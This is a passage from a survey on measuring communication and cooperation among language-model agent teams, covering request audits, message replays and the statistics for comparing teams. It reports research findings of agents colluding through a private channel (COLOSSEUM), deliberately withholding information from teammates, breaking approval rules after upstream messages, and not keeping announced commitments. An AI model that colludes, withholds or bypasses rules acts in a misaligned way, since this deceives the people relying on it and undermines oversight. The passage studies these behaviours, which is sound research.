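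The reference is meant to describe the fastest run, and fetching the dish early delays Bob. A lower score for Alice is therefore reasonable as a measure of efficiency but misleading as a measure of progress, because fetching the dish counts as wasted effort even though Bob serves the soup in it. If Bob had asked for the dish first, his request would also have counted as a failure to initiate.

Waiting causes a similar problem. Bob must wait until Alice delivers the slices, but his reference contains no waits. Counting each wait as an action would lower his score for something he could not avoid.

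In an open world, the number of correct sequences grows too quickly to list. If three agents must each collect wood from a different one of ten trees, they can choose their trees in 720 ways, not counting the possible orders of later tasks. A checklist of results, such as "the pumpkin is in slices" and "a dish is on the counter", would allow any order and could be scored directly from the state of the world. It would not detect wasted actions, so a researcher would need to count those separately.

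### Choosing between constraints and trajectories

The two families of measures fail in different places. These examples use a threshold of three for the iron and β = 1 for the trajectory scores:

| What happens | Violation deficits | Trajectory score |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents each walk to the iron and strike once, all at different steps | Timing 2/3 on every attempt | 1 for each agent, with no iron |
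| Two agents strike one iron deposit together while the third strikes another | Timing and position above 0 at both deposits | 1 for each agent if both deposits are on the list |
| Three agents each waste 40 actions, then complete all ten in the reference and collect the iron together | 0 | 0.33 for each agent |

The first row shows that a trajectory score does not measure whether agents act at the same time. Each agent performed the right actions in the right order, and the formula does not compare when different agents acted.

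The second row has a different cause. The formula compares each agent with the reference it matches best, so the agents can receive full marks for following two incompatible plans. Choosing one reference for the whole team before averaging would correct the trajectory scores. The problem matters less in Collab-Overcooked, where Bob can't make much progress on a plan that Alice isn't following. The deficits in the second row assume that the researcher counts only the agents striking the deposit in question.

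Violation deficits are the better choice when the rules of the world specify exactly what several agents must do together but there are many ways to prepare for it, as in mining in MA-Crafter and pushing blocks in CUBE. They require no list of correct sequences and can be calculated for any team that attempts the task. They would reveal little in the separate kitchens, because no action there needs two cooks at the same time.

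Trajectory scores suit short jobs with a fixed order of work, especially when the researcher wants to know whether a failure began with the request or the response. They also detect wasted effort between attempts, which the deficits don't measure. Before relying on trajectory scores, a researcher should have people or a search program complete the tasks in as many ways as possible and check that every successful run receives a reasonable score.

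Many jobs need both kinds of score. In MA-Crafter, an agent makes a stone pickaxe in a nearly fixed order: gather wood, place a table, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone and make the stone pickaxe. A checklist or trajectory score can track each agent's progress, counting a pickaxe received from a partner as an alternative route. Once the agents start to strike the iron, the joint deficit shows how many more of them had to qualify, and the separate deficits show whether they were late, out of reach or badly equipped.

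## Testing whether messages change what agents do

A team can meet every constraint on the iron without any agent having heeded a message, and agents can heed every message and still come away with nothing. Whether messages changed what agents did is therefore a separate question from how well the team performed. Researchers use four kinds of evidence to answer it, listed here from weakest to strongest:

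| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The messages alone | What agents talk about and whether they come to agree in words | Whether anybody acted on the talk |
| Each request and its outcome | Whether the partner did the thing, and when | Whether the partner would have done it anyway |
| Plans before and after a message, and the actions that followed | Whether agents changed course after a message and did what they announced | Whether something else caused the change |
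| The same moment, replayed with a different message | Whether the message changed what the receiver did | Whether such messages matter at other moments |

### Measures of the talk alone

The easiest measures need only a transcript. *Tracing Coordination Dynamics in Multi-Turn LLM Discussions*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, simulated 7,500 discussions in which language models devised labels for data and revised them over several rounds. It used more than 125,000 utterances to track how stable each agent's labels were, how consistent its statements were in meaning, and how confident its wording was. The groups converged in both wording and meaning. Some agents influenced others more than they were influenced, and exchanges resembled negotiation even though no prompt had assigned roles.

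In that task the labels are the output, so agreement in words is part of the result. In an embodied task, the agents must still act on what they agreed. Three agents can agree completely in words to "collect the iron together" while standing at two different deposits. More talk doesn't necessarily mean better performance either. In *AgentWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in an online role-playing game, the model that chatted most came third of four.

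Measures of talk are more useful when they account for what each agent has seen. In their household experiment, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür score a message's novelty as the share of the objects it mentions that the sender has seen but the receiver has not. When sending a message used up a turn, only 59 of 511 mentions (12%) met this criterion. When messages were free, 31 of 375 did (8%), and agents often repeated nearly identical status updates. These figures limit how much the messages could have told the receiver about objects the sender had seen, but they don't measure whether the receiver used any of that information.

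### Signalling and listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if another agent's message changes its behaviour. The paper found that positive signalling can occur without positive listening.

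Their agents were small neural networks that learned by trial and error, not language models. Two agents played a game in which each agent's reward depended on both agents' choices, according to a payoff table that changed every round. Before choosing, they exchanged symbols with no fixed meaning. The researchers measured signalling by speaker consistency, which is how much an agent's message reduces uncertainty about its own next action. Speaker consistency is zero if the message and the action are unrelated.

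With two actions per agent, speaker consistency averaged 0.202, which suggested that the agents were announcing their intentions. The researchers then trained new agents and replaced every message with a random one before the partner could read it. Speaker consistency was nearly the same, at 0.198, even though no agent's message could have influenced its partner.

The agents' messages and actions were related by accident, because the same layers of each network produced both. When the researchers used separate networks for the two, speaker consistency fell to 0.028. The messages were also redundant, because an agent could predict its partner's choice almost as well from the payoff table alone.

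Language-model agents have a similar weakness. The same model writes an agent's message and its plan, often from nearly the same prompt, so the two tend to match whether or not anybody reads the message. Messages are also likely to be redundant. In CUBE, every agent knows the positions of all the others, so "I am on the left of the block" can be true without giving the receiver any new information.

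An analysis of logs can also miss an agent's use of messages. Suppose Agent 0 announces that it is at the iron, and Agent 1 responds by walking there if it has a stone pickaxe and by making one if it doesn't. Agent 1 uses the message every time, but an analyst who averages over both situations may find no link between the message and any particular action. Lowe and colleagues show that one common measure of coordination fails in this way because it leaves out the situation in which the agent received the message.

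### Following requests to their outcomes

A request is easier to test than a general remark, because it names something that the partner can do. An analyst lists the requests and searches the log for the action that fulfils each one. Here is an invented example from a Collab-Overcooked run in which the cooks receive two orders for pumpkin soup. Bob makes these requests of Alice:

| Request | Step sent | Step Bob needs it | Step Alice does it |
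|---|---|---|---|
| Pumpkin slices | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| A dish | 8 | 20 | 26 |
| More pumpkin slices | 12 | 28 | 24 |
| A dish (repeated) | 22 | 20 | 26 |
| A second dish | 30 | 40 | 31 |
| Clear an eggplant off the counter | 33 | 45 | Never |

The cooks served both soups, so their success rate was 100%. Bob made five different requests, one of them twice. Alice fulfilled four of the five (80%) and did three in time (60%). Bob spent six steps waiting for the first dish.

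The result depends on what counts as late. If the analyst gives Alice ten steps for each request, only two of the five succeed, and the second batch of slices counts as a failure even though it arrived before Bob could use it. If the analyst counted the repeated request separately, Alice would look quick, because she produced the dish four steps after Bob asked again.

*Beyond Task Success* audits real runs of Collab-Overcooked along these lines and combines the audit with a measure of interdependence. The late and unanswered requests it found are a sign of poor coordination, but an audit can't establish that a request caused the action that followed. Alice may already have been carrying the second dish when Bob asked for it at step 30. A correct action soon after a request may also be a response to the software that corrects agents' actions.

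### Refusing to help and failing to ask

An unfulfilled request may mean that the partner was unwilling to help, or that it tried and failed. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) separates these explanations by automating half of the exchange. Its agents are not embodied, so distance and timing can't explain a failure to help. Ten agents take turns for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four of the 100 pieces of information scattered among the agents. A public directory lists who holds each piece. There is no penalty for asking, and an agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy. All the agents are instructed to maximise the group's revenue.

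A simple program that asks for everything it needs, sends everything on request and submits each task when ready completed an average of 204 tasks. The researchers compared teams of language-model agents with this ceiling in three versions of the game. In the ordinary version, the agents did everything themselves. In the second, software made all the requests and the agents only decided whether to answer. In the third, software answered every request truthfully and the agents only had to ask and submit. These are the results for four of the eight models, all of them now old:

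| Model | Response rate, ordinary version | Tasks, ordinary version | Tasks, automatic requests | Tasks, automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 60% | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66% | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3-mini | 95% | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 108% | 79% | 99% | 89% |

The task columns give percentages of the ceiling. The response rate is the number of truthful answers as a percentage of requests. It can exceed 100% because it includes information that agents sent without being asked, so an agent's unsolicited help can hide requests it ignored. Tracking each request individually avoids this.

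o3 and Gemini-2.5-Flash had similar response rates, but the automated versions showed that they had opposite problems. Teams running o3 did well once software answered their requests, so they could ask and submit competently but were weak at answering. Gemini-2.5-Flash answered well but was poor at asking or submitting. An audit of requests in the ordinary version would have revealed the unanswered requests in both teams, but not this difference.

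Yadav and colleagues interpret the poor answering as withholding, and the agents' private reasoning contains explicit decisions to hold information back. Withholding may not fully explain o3-mini's results. It seemed to answer almost everything in the ordinary version, yet its team's output fell by two thirds when software made the requests instead. The software requests every missing piece in every round, so o3-mini may have handled long lists of requests poorly. Varying the number of requests would test this.

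### Comparing plans with actions

Comparing an agent's messages and plans with the log of its actions tests whether partners could have relied on what it said it would do. In *CivBench* (2026), agents playing the strategy game Civilization VI periodically write down their commitments. The benchmark gives full credit for each commitment the agent carries out within ten turns and half credit for partial execution. An agent that made ten commitments, kept five and partly kept two would score 0.6. All the models tested left a substantial fraction of their commitments undone. The agents made these commitments to themselves, but *CooperBench* (2026) found the same problem between agents writing software together, which told each other their plans and then did not follow through.

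*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares what agents say with what they do in teams where some members might conspire against the rest. The agents are not embodied. They schedule meetings, divide up software jobs or arrange hospital transfers by talking and then each making a choice. Two of them also have a private channel.

A language model scored the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. The score for actions was based on regret, the extra reward an agent could have had by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. If the two conspirators average a regret of 1 and the others average 4, the conspirators have an advantage of 3.

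The researchers tested 19 models. When they told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, the collusion score for messages rose by at least one point in 15 models, and the pair's advantage also rose in 15. But the two measures had a weak negative correlation (−0.14), so models with higher message scores did not tend to gain more. Nakamura and colleagues describe cases of "collusion on paper", in which agents planned in text to collude but often chose non-collusive actions.

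Without the instruction to collude, the message score rose by a point or more in only two models. The pair's advantage rose in 11, but random variation alone would produce a rise in about half of the models even if the private channel had no effect.

An agent may mean what it says and still be unable to do it. In the hospital, some pairs of agents had instructions to harm the whole system. Pairs that included the agent in charge of shared resources did considerable damage, with overall regret between 0.16 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. A pair of ordinary departments running Kimi-K2 reached only 0.07, about the same as an honest team. The researchers attribute the weaker effect of such pairs to the few actions open to them. Agents with good intentions can also be hindered, as when the cow delayed Agent 2 on its way to the iron.

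Keeping to a plan can also be a mistake. If Agent 1 announces that it will fetch wood and then learns that the team has plenty, it should do something else. The *CivBench* score also doesn't account for whether a commitment still makes sense. An analyst could treat an agent as released from a commitment when it tells its partners of the change in time for them to adjust.

So far, this comparison concerns signalling, because it checks an agent's words against its own actions. Plans can also provide evidence of listening if the log includes the receiver's plan from before the message arrived. For example, Agent 2's earlier plan to go to the coal roughly predicts what it would have done without Agent 0's proposal. An audit of requests has no such prediction. However, the prediction could be wrong, because Agent 2 might have changed its plan even without the proposal.

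### Replaying one moment

To find out, an experimenter can return to the moment before Agent 2 read the message and change only the message. In a simulation, this takes four steps:

1. Save the state of the world and each agent's memory, plan and prompt.
2. Remove or alter the message, including any copy in the receiver's memory.
3. Ask the receiver's model for its decision many times, because it may answer differently each time.
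4. Let the world run on for a fixed number of steps to see whether the decision affects the task.

Here are invented results for Agent 2 at step 71, with 20 replays for each version of the message. Agent 1 receives the original proposal in every replay.

| What Agent 2 receives | Heads for iron deposit 7 | Heads for iron deposit 9 | Carries on to the coal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 0 | 0 | 20 |
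| A neutral message of the same length | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| The original, proposing to meet at deposit 7 | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| The same proposal, naming deposit 9 | 2 | 14 | 4 |

Agent 2 goes to the iron 85 percentage points more often with the original message than with no message. Part of this difference comes from the interruption, since Agent 2 never reconsiders its plan if no message arrives. The neutral message, which interrupts Agent 2 without proposing anything, sends it to the iron in 6 of 20 replays. The interruption therefore accounts for 30 points of the difference, and the content of the original message accounts for the other 55.

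The version of the message with the wrong deposit tests whether Agent 2 used its details. Agent 2 usually went to that deposit, so it was responding to more than the general idea of mining iron.

Twenty replays give only a rough estimate. The 95% interval for the 55-point effect runs from about 30 to 80 points. With a single replay of each version, even a large difference in behaviour could have been due to chance.

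Lowe and colleagues propose a related measure, the causal influence of communication. For one situation, it is

Σₘ *p*(*m*) Σₐ *p*(*a* | *m*) log₂ [*p*(*a* | *m*) / *p*(*a*)],

where *p*(*m*) is the probability that the sender sends message *m*, *p*(*a* | *m*) is the probability that the receiver takes action *a* when the experimenter delivers *m*, and *p*(*a*) is the average over all the messages. Suppose Agent 0 is equally likely to send the original or the neutral message, and the action is whether Agent 2 heads for deposit 7. The probabilities are 0.85 and 0.30, with an average of 0.575, and the influence is 0.24 bits. It would be 0 if Agent 2 did the same thing either way and 1 if the message completely determined its choice. In the payoff games, influence was within 2% of its lowest possible value in 89% of the games with two actions and in almost all of those with eight, which confirmed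 that the agents were hardly listening.

A message can change an action without helping the task. Suppose the team gets the iron in 8 of the 20 replays with the original message and in 1 of the 20 with the neutral one. The effect on getting the iron is 35 percentage points, smaller than the 55-point effect on Agent 2's choice, because Agent 2 sometimes sets out for the iron but arrives late. An experimenter should report both effects.

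### What replays have found outside embodied worlds

Most replays with language-model agents use tasks in which the agents have no bodies. In *SwarmSafe-Delta*, Zhu (2026) tested agents on simulated office work, such as payments that need approval. Two specialists and a coordinator discussed a task, and a fourth agent then chose to check the requirements before proceeding, to proceed without checking, or to do nothing. Zhu generated each discussion once, kept it fixed, and gave the fourth agent either the coordinator's real message, a neutral message in the same format, or no message.

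In the first set of tasks, the fourth agent had everything it needed to act safely. It broke the rules in 1.0% of 960 cases with no message, 5.0% with the neutral message and 21.4% with the real one. The content of the message therefore added about 16 points, and receiving any message at all added about 4. In a second set, only the real message explained how to look up a necessary fact. Delivering it raised the rate of safe completion by 74 points compared with no message. Zhu built the two sets to have opposite needs, so the results show that the method can detect both harm and benefit but don't measure how often either occurs in practice.

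*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reversed a message's conclusion while keeping its format, its citations and the receiver's own evidence the same. In all 11 combinations of model and question set, changing a right conclusion to a wrong one lowered the receiver's accuracy. The receivers were therefore responding to the message's conclusion, not just to getting a message of that length.

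An experimenter can also change who a message appears to come from. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) replayed choices in simple games under seven conditions, one of which kept the partner's exact words but presented them as the agent's own. This separates the effect of the words from the effect of knowing that a partner said them. The distinction matters in the iron example because "I will be at deposit 7" is useful only if it comes from an agent that is going there.

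Experimenters can also locate a fault by improving the message. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) lists three requirements: the format must be able to carry the necessary information, the sender must select that information, and the receiver must use it correctly. If Agent 2 still goes to the wrong deposit after the experimenter supplies a complete and accurate message, it isn't using the information correctly. If it now goes to the right deposit, the original message probably left something out.

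### Noise and repetition

Replays can be misleading partly because language models sometimes change their answers after changes that should not matter. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) examined question-answering agents that can skip a helper's message. It calculated how many more questions the agents would get right if an ideal judge decided, for each question, whether to skip the message. It then repeated the calculation using changes that carried no relevant information. In the median case, these changes produced 84% as much apparent gain as the option to skip messages. Most of the apparent effect of messages was therefore instability in the answers. A replay needs a neutral condition and repeated runs of the original to show how much behaviour varies by itself.

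The second problem is repetition. If Agents 0 and 1 both tell Agent 2 to come to deposit 7, removing either message may change nothing, because the other is enough. An experimenter who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) found that messages were often redundant in a meeting-scheduling task where some agents falsely claimed that a participant was travelling. Of 220 cases in which an agent had accepted the claim, 188 involved redundant messages. Removing the single most necessary message still left false answers in 50% of cases. Removing about eight of the 17 messages in a typical conversation, chosen by the strength of their influence, reduced false answers to 4%. Removing the same number at random left 41%, so shortening the conversation does not alone explain the improvement.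 For an embodied team, an experimenter should group messages that make the same claim and remove the whole group.

### Few replays with embodied agents

Few experiments remove or alter individual messages between embodied language-model agents. They usually switch off communication for the whole run. *MECoBench* (2026) did this with embodied teams and found that performance fell, especially on sequential tasks and in larger teams. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found that removing communication lowered coordination scores more than removing memory or reasoning did. These results suggest that messages helped at some point in the run, but they can't show which message changed which action.

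Lowe and colleagues warn that switching off the channel may itself cause a neural network to fail, because its input changes in an unfamiliar way, even if the messages contained nothing useful. They recommend training separate agents with and without communication. The equivalent for language-model agents is to give the silent team its own prompt. Otherwise, an agent told to wait for a leader's directives might wait forever, and the experimenter would mistake this for proof that the directives were valuable.

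Small effects are hard to interpret. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) trained agents without language models in a grid world, then replaced all their messages with zeros. Success fell from 89.4% to 88.6%, and the paper presents this as confirmation that the agents were using the messages. A drop of less than one percentage point could equally come from the unfamiliar input or from chance.

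GenCoord is the closest embodied example of altering a single message. In it, two Minecraft agents must work out who should build a crafting table. One agent proposes a division of work, its partner accepts or suggests an alternative, and the first agent revises its proposal. Zhu and colleagues kept the world and the agents' information fixed and replaced the partner's correct response with the opposite one. DeepSeek completed 419 of 480 tasks (87.3%) with the correct response and none with the wrong one.

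Part of this 87-point gap follows from the system's rules. Software rejects a revised proposal that doesn't fit the response, so an agent that ignored a wrong response would also have failed. In 403 of the 480 trials with a wrong response, DeepSeek wrote a proposal that fitted it, which is better evidence that it used the message. The agents then carried out all 403 proposals and delivered the table, but the wrong agent built it because of the message.

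These messages are short and structured, and the partner responds by a fixed rule, so the result may not hold in free conversation. EmCoop would be a good place to test this, because its world pauses while agents think and its log already records the plan that each message interrupted. The experimenter would also need to save the full state of the world and each agent's memory when the message interrupts the plan.

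An experimenter can't return physical robots to an earlier moment, but could withhold or replace a small, random share of their messages over many runs and compare what the receivers do next. This needs far more data than a replay because no two moments are quite the same. The experimenter must also exempt any message that prevents a collision.

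## Comparing teams and checking the measures

A message can change what an agent does and still hinder the team more than it helps. When Agent 0 proposed a meeting at the iron, all three agents stood still for 19 seconds while they read, thought and planned. Comparing teams therefore requires measuring how much their talk hinders them as well as what they achieve, and running each team often enough to tell a real difference from luck. The measures also need testing, because a number labelled "cooperation" may measure something else.

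### Who may speak, and in what order

A communication structure is the rule for who may send messages to whom, and in what order. Yang and colleagues describe it as a set of one-way links between agents. EmCoop has four structures:

| Structure | Who may send messages to whom | Links, three agents | Links, six agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Nobody sends messages | 0 | 0 |
| Centralized | A leader messages every follower, and each follower replies to the leader | 4 | 10 |
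| Debate | Agents speak in a fixed order, each to those who come after it | 3 | 15 |
| Decentralized | Any agent messages any other, up to a limit per step | 6 | 30 |

COOP² compares silent teams with teams that have a leader and with teams that talk in a chain, where agents also speak in a fixed order.

The structures affect how long agents wait as well as how much they say. A leader waits for a reply from every follower before making its own plan, so one slow follower holds up the whole team. In a debate, the last speaker can't start until all the others have finished. Decentralized agents can write at the same time, but each may then have several messages to read.

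A structure's name can be misleading. In seven of EmCoop's eight debates between two agents, one agent sent every message. One pair sent 12 messages, with an average of 6 per agent and a standard deviation of 6, so one agent must have sent all 12. The silent agent read the messages and then made its plan. Most people would call this advice rather than debate, and the results should be read as measuring the effect of one agent advising another.

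The table lists 24 messages for the eighth pair and an average of 8 per agent, which implies a team of three instead of two. The other communicating teams in that group (two DeepSeek-V3.2 agents in the easy setting of MA-Crafter) have the same problem, so none of these figures are reliable for comparing teams of two with teams of three.

### What talk costs

Yang and colleagues record several costs of communication:

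| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Messages | The messages that agents send |
| Interruptions | The times a message stops an agent that is waiting or carrying out a plan |
| Replanning rate | The share of interruptions after which the agent makes a new plan instead of resuming the old one |
| Waiting time | The time an agent spends holding a plan while another agent has none |
| Decision time | The time an agent spends deciding what to do, which in COOP² leaves out waiting |

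A message count gives a one-word reply the same weight as a page of instructions. In EmCoop, leaders and followers nearly always sent equal numbers of messages, which suggests that the count also records a leader's broadcast only once, however many followers read it. In a team of six, one broadcast gives five agents something to read and can interrupt all five of their plans. The number of interruptions is often a better measure of how much the messages disrupted the team's work.

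The replanning rate has no ideal value. In the hard setting of MA-Crafter, three DeepSeek-V3.2 agents with decentralized communication sent 123 messages and were interrupted 30 times. They resumed their old plans after 93% of the interruptions, so most of the messages changed no agent's plan. A rate near 100% could be just as wasteful if agents kept dropping sensible plans whenever a teammate sent a message.

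Total decision time doesn't show how long a team was delayed, because agents can think at the same time. Suppose three agents each need 20 seconds to make a plan. If they all think at once, their total decision time is 60 seconds, but the team is delayed by only 20. If each has to hear from the previous speaker first, the total is still 60 seconds, but the team is delayed by all 60. COOP²'s decision time excludes the waiting that causes the extra 40 seconds of delay, so an experimenter should also report how much real time passed.

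The choice of efficiency measure can change which team looks most efficient. EmCoop also measures decision overhead, the number of stages (reasoning, waiting, executing or interrupted) that agents pass through per environment step. Yang and colleagues write that silent agents have the lowest overhead, but their MA-Crafter table shows this in only four of the eight comparisons. Teams with a leader have the lowest overhead in the other four. Silent teams have the lowest average decision time in all eight.

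They also write that nothing interrupts the plans of agents who don't communicate, but the same table lists 1 to 30 interruptions for silent teams, so the count must have included something besides messages. The CUBE table in COOP² lists none for silent teams, as the definition implies.

### Putting talk on the clock

The world in these experiments pauses while agents think, so talking does not count toward a limit on environment steps. COOP² instead limits real (wall-clock) time.

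If the budget is 20 minutes, a silent team that averages 10 seconds per environment step gets 120 steps. A team that talks and averages 20 seconds per step gets 60, so it has to achieve twice as much per step to match the silent team.

The CUBE results for teams of six show costs of this kind:

| Model | Structure | Score | Steps | Score per step | Messages | Interruptions | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
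| GPT-5.4-mini | Silent | 3 | 86 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 192 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Leader | 0 | 75 | 0.00 | 126 | 97 | 342 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Chain | 3 | 39 | 0.08 | 66 | 52 | 311 |
| GPT-5.4 | Silent | 1 | 49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 234 |
| GPT-5.4 | Leader | 6 | 59 | 0.10 | 55 | 40 | 324 |
| GPT-5.4 | Chain | 1 | 23 | 0.04 | 35 | 28 | 333 |

Chain teams completed only 45% to 47% as many steps as silent teams in all four comparisons. In teams of three, chain teams completed 54 steps against 116 with one model and 37 against 78 with the other. The scores varied much more. Teams with a leader had the worst score for one model and the best for the other, but each row appears to come from a single run, so luck could explain either result.

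Measuring time in real seconds includes delays that have nothing to do with the team. In EmCoop, two DeepSeek-V3.2 agents debating in the easy setting of CUBE had an average decision time of 314, apparently in seconds, with a standard deviation of 298, so one agent must have taken about 612 and the other about 16. The other three DeepSeek pairs in that setting averaged between 13 and 48. A single reply that took ten minutes to arrive would explain the difference, and it could have ruined the run under a wall-clock budget. A budget in real time also favours models that run on faster computers. The experiments with games that don't pause avoided both problems by measuring time in tokens.

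In HiddenCoop, the set of household tasks with hidden joint-carrying requirements, Cai and colleagues give the two agents a single time limit for physical actions and communication, so talking leaves less time to act.

Which messages are worth sending depends on the penalty for communicating. If the penalty grows with message length, as speaking time does, "sofa in the bedroom needs two" incurs a much smaller one than a paragraph of encouragement and may be more useful. Agents also save time by staying quiet when nothing has changed. In DPGP, a planning method by Cai and colleagues, agents continue their current actions until something requires a new plan, such as a relevant discovery, a failed action or a newly confirmed need for two carriers.

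### The COOP² experiment

COOP² covers 36 settings, which combine three models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Llama-Scout), teams of three and six, and different communication structures. Newer models now exist, so anyone choosing a structure for a current team should look for reruns or repeat the comparison. The MA-Crafter results are averages over five runs. They include these two pairs of teams:

| Team in MA-Crafter | Score, silent | Score, with a leader | Difference, in standard errors |
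|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-5.4 agents | 809 | 267 | 2.7 |
| Six GPT-5.4-mini agents | 87 | 142 | 1.3 |

We should check that the pattern in this table exists before trying to explain it. If it does, one possible explanation is that strong models in small teams can manage without a leader, who only slows them down, while weaker models in large teams need one.

The standard error estimates how far a measured difference would typically differ from the true one if the whole experiment were repeated. It depends on the number of runs and how much scores vary between them. For the GPT-5.4 teams, the difference is 542 points and the standard error is about 200. With only five runs per team, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 2.7 standard errors about 3% to 5% of the time. The silent team probably did better, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

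The GPT-5.4-mini teams differ by 55 points, with a standard error of about 42. If the leader made no difference, chance would still produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. The leader may have helped, had no effect or even done some harm, so the claim that weaker models need a leader has little support. If the true difference is 55 points, an experimenter would need about 23 runs of each team, rather than the five used here, for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold.

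Having 36 settings makes the problem worse, because there are dozens of pairs to compare and about one in 20 would pass the 5% threshold even if structure never mattered. A reader who picks the most striking contrast from the table is likely to pick one of these. Choosing the important comparisons before running the experiment helps. Giving every structure the same maps also helps, so that a lucky starting position doesn't favour one of them.

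The ranking also depends on the choice of score. Three Llama-Scout agents talking in a chain rank last on total score but first on score per step. Dividing by steps favors teams that take few steps, whatever the reason. Suppose one team gathers a piece of wood worth one point and runs out of time after five steps, while another earns 20 points in 200 steps. The first has twice the score per step, but it never reached the harder tasks that slow teams down. Score per step would be useful if each movement used up a limited resource, as with a battery-powered robot. Total score is the fairer comparison for teams with a fixed amount of time.

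COOP² also reports dependency failure inconsistently, as 93% in the text and 0.57 in the table. The two figures might measure different things, such as the share of attempts with any shortfall and the average size of the shortfall. Otherwise, one of them is a mistake. Either way, the table's constraint scores share the weakness of being averaged over whatever each team chose to attempt.

The silent agents' score of 809 also does not show that they cooperated. In COOP², one agent can gather wood or stone alone, so the three agents might have earned most of their points separately. Only a breakdown of the score by participation threshold would show whether they did.

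Even a reliable difference between silent and led teams would not show what caused it. A leader's messages take time, interrupt plans and contain instructions, any of which could lower the score. An experimenter could run both teams again with a limit on steps instead of time. If the led team caught up, lost time was the problem; if not, the interruptions or the instructions were the more likely cause.

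### Agreement between plans

Teams with a leader might at least be expected to agree on what they are doing. EmCoop has a measure for this, plan coherence, which rises as the agents' plans become more consistent with one another. Yang and colleagues found that led teams had the highest coherence in most settings, that debating agents often criticised one another and committed to different plans, and that decentralized teams sent the most messages. These are the coherence scores for three agents running GPT-5.2, on a scale from 0 to 1:

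| Structure | MA-Crafter, easy | MA-Crafter, hard | CUBE, easy | CUBE, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Debate | 0.04 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Centralized | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Decentralized | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.82 |

The finding about leaders holds in MA-Crafter, where led teams ranked first in seven of the eight comparisons across both models and team sizes, but not in CUBE, where silent agents often agreed more than led ones. Since copies of one model often make similar choices, high coherence is weak evidence that agents have coordinated their plans.

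Agreement isn't always desirable either. In the easy setting of MA-Crafter, one agent can collect any resource alone, so three agents with the same plan are probably wasting the work of two. Yang and colleagues observed that leaders of three-agent teams often gave the same task to several followers. The GPT-5.2 team with a leader had the highest coherence in that setting and was the slowest to gain capabilities, such as tools and resources. It made 0.26 gains per step, compared with 0.29 for the silent team and 0.61 for the debating team.

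In the hard setting the agents do need to converge on one deposit. The led team's coherence rose to 0.94 there, but agreement was not enough to produce capability gains, which were zero for all four structures. EmCoop's tables give the variation between agents but not between runs, so small differences between structures deserve little weight in any of these comparisons.

### Changing the conditions to test a measure

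Plan coherence shows why a measure needs testing before anyone uses it to rank teams. Researchers can test a measure by changing a condition that should affect cooperation and checking whether the measure changes as expected. If a measure of coordinated timing stays the same when one agent always arrives late, it doesn't measure timing. EmCoop's improvement ratios for CUBE fail this kind of test because they never changed.

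Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSim*, tested measures of collaboration by changing conditions that researchers had already studied in human teams. They used four tasks from that research, none of which gives the agents bodies:

- In Shape Factory, agents make one shape cheaply but need others to fill their orders, so they have to trade.
- In DayTrader, agents put money into private investments or into a group fund that pays more overall but shares its returns equally.
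- In Hidden Profile, three agents choose a candidate. The facts they all know favour the wrong one, and they can find the right one only by pooling the facts each holds alone.
- In the Map Task, a guide describes a route in words, and a follower with a different map tries to draw it.

The researchers limited how often agents could write or how long their messages could be, let agents see more of what their partners were doing, and varied the size of the group. Each of four models played with two prompts, an ordinary one and one that added advice from theories of human collaboration, such as keeping track of what teammates know. They recorded outcomes and behaviour, and after every action they asked the agent about the situation, its partners' intentions and its own plan.

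In DayTrader, the limit on communication required each agent to take at least five actions between messages. It clearly worked, because the number of messages fell for all four models with both prompts. The cooperation rate, which is the share of investments that went to the group fund, should have fallen as well:

| Model | Ordinary prompt, no limit | Ordinary prompt, limit | Theory prompt, no limit | Theory prompt, limit |
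|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 | 61.2% | 0% | 82.9% | 5% |
| Qwen3.6 | 0% | 0% | 56.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.5% | 0% | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| Claude 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 83.1% | 6.7% |

Cooperation dropped in five of the eight cases in Chen and colleagues' table, although they report a drop in all four models. Two other cases started at zero and could not fall, and in the eighth, Qwen3.6 with the theory prompt, cooperation rose by 26 points. The measure mostly moved in the expected direction, but a test needs to start at a level from which the measure can both rise and fall.

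A measure can also change for reasons unrelated to what it is meant to measure. In the Map Task, communication efficiency fell in seven of eight cases when agents were limited to six words per message. Efficiency here means progress along the route per message, and agents need more messages to say the same thing when each one is shorter. With the ordinary prompt, the GPT-5.5 pair went from 12 messages to 43, while its drawing accuracy rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.55. The fall in efficiency may only reflect the shorter messages. Progress per word would be a better measure for this test.

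The same problem affects Hidden Profile, where messages were limited to 15 words. One measure is the share of messages that name the right candidate and mention a privately held fact about that candidate. A 15-word message has less room for both than a longer one, so the share can fall even if the agents pool just as many facts.

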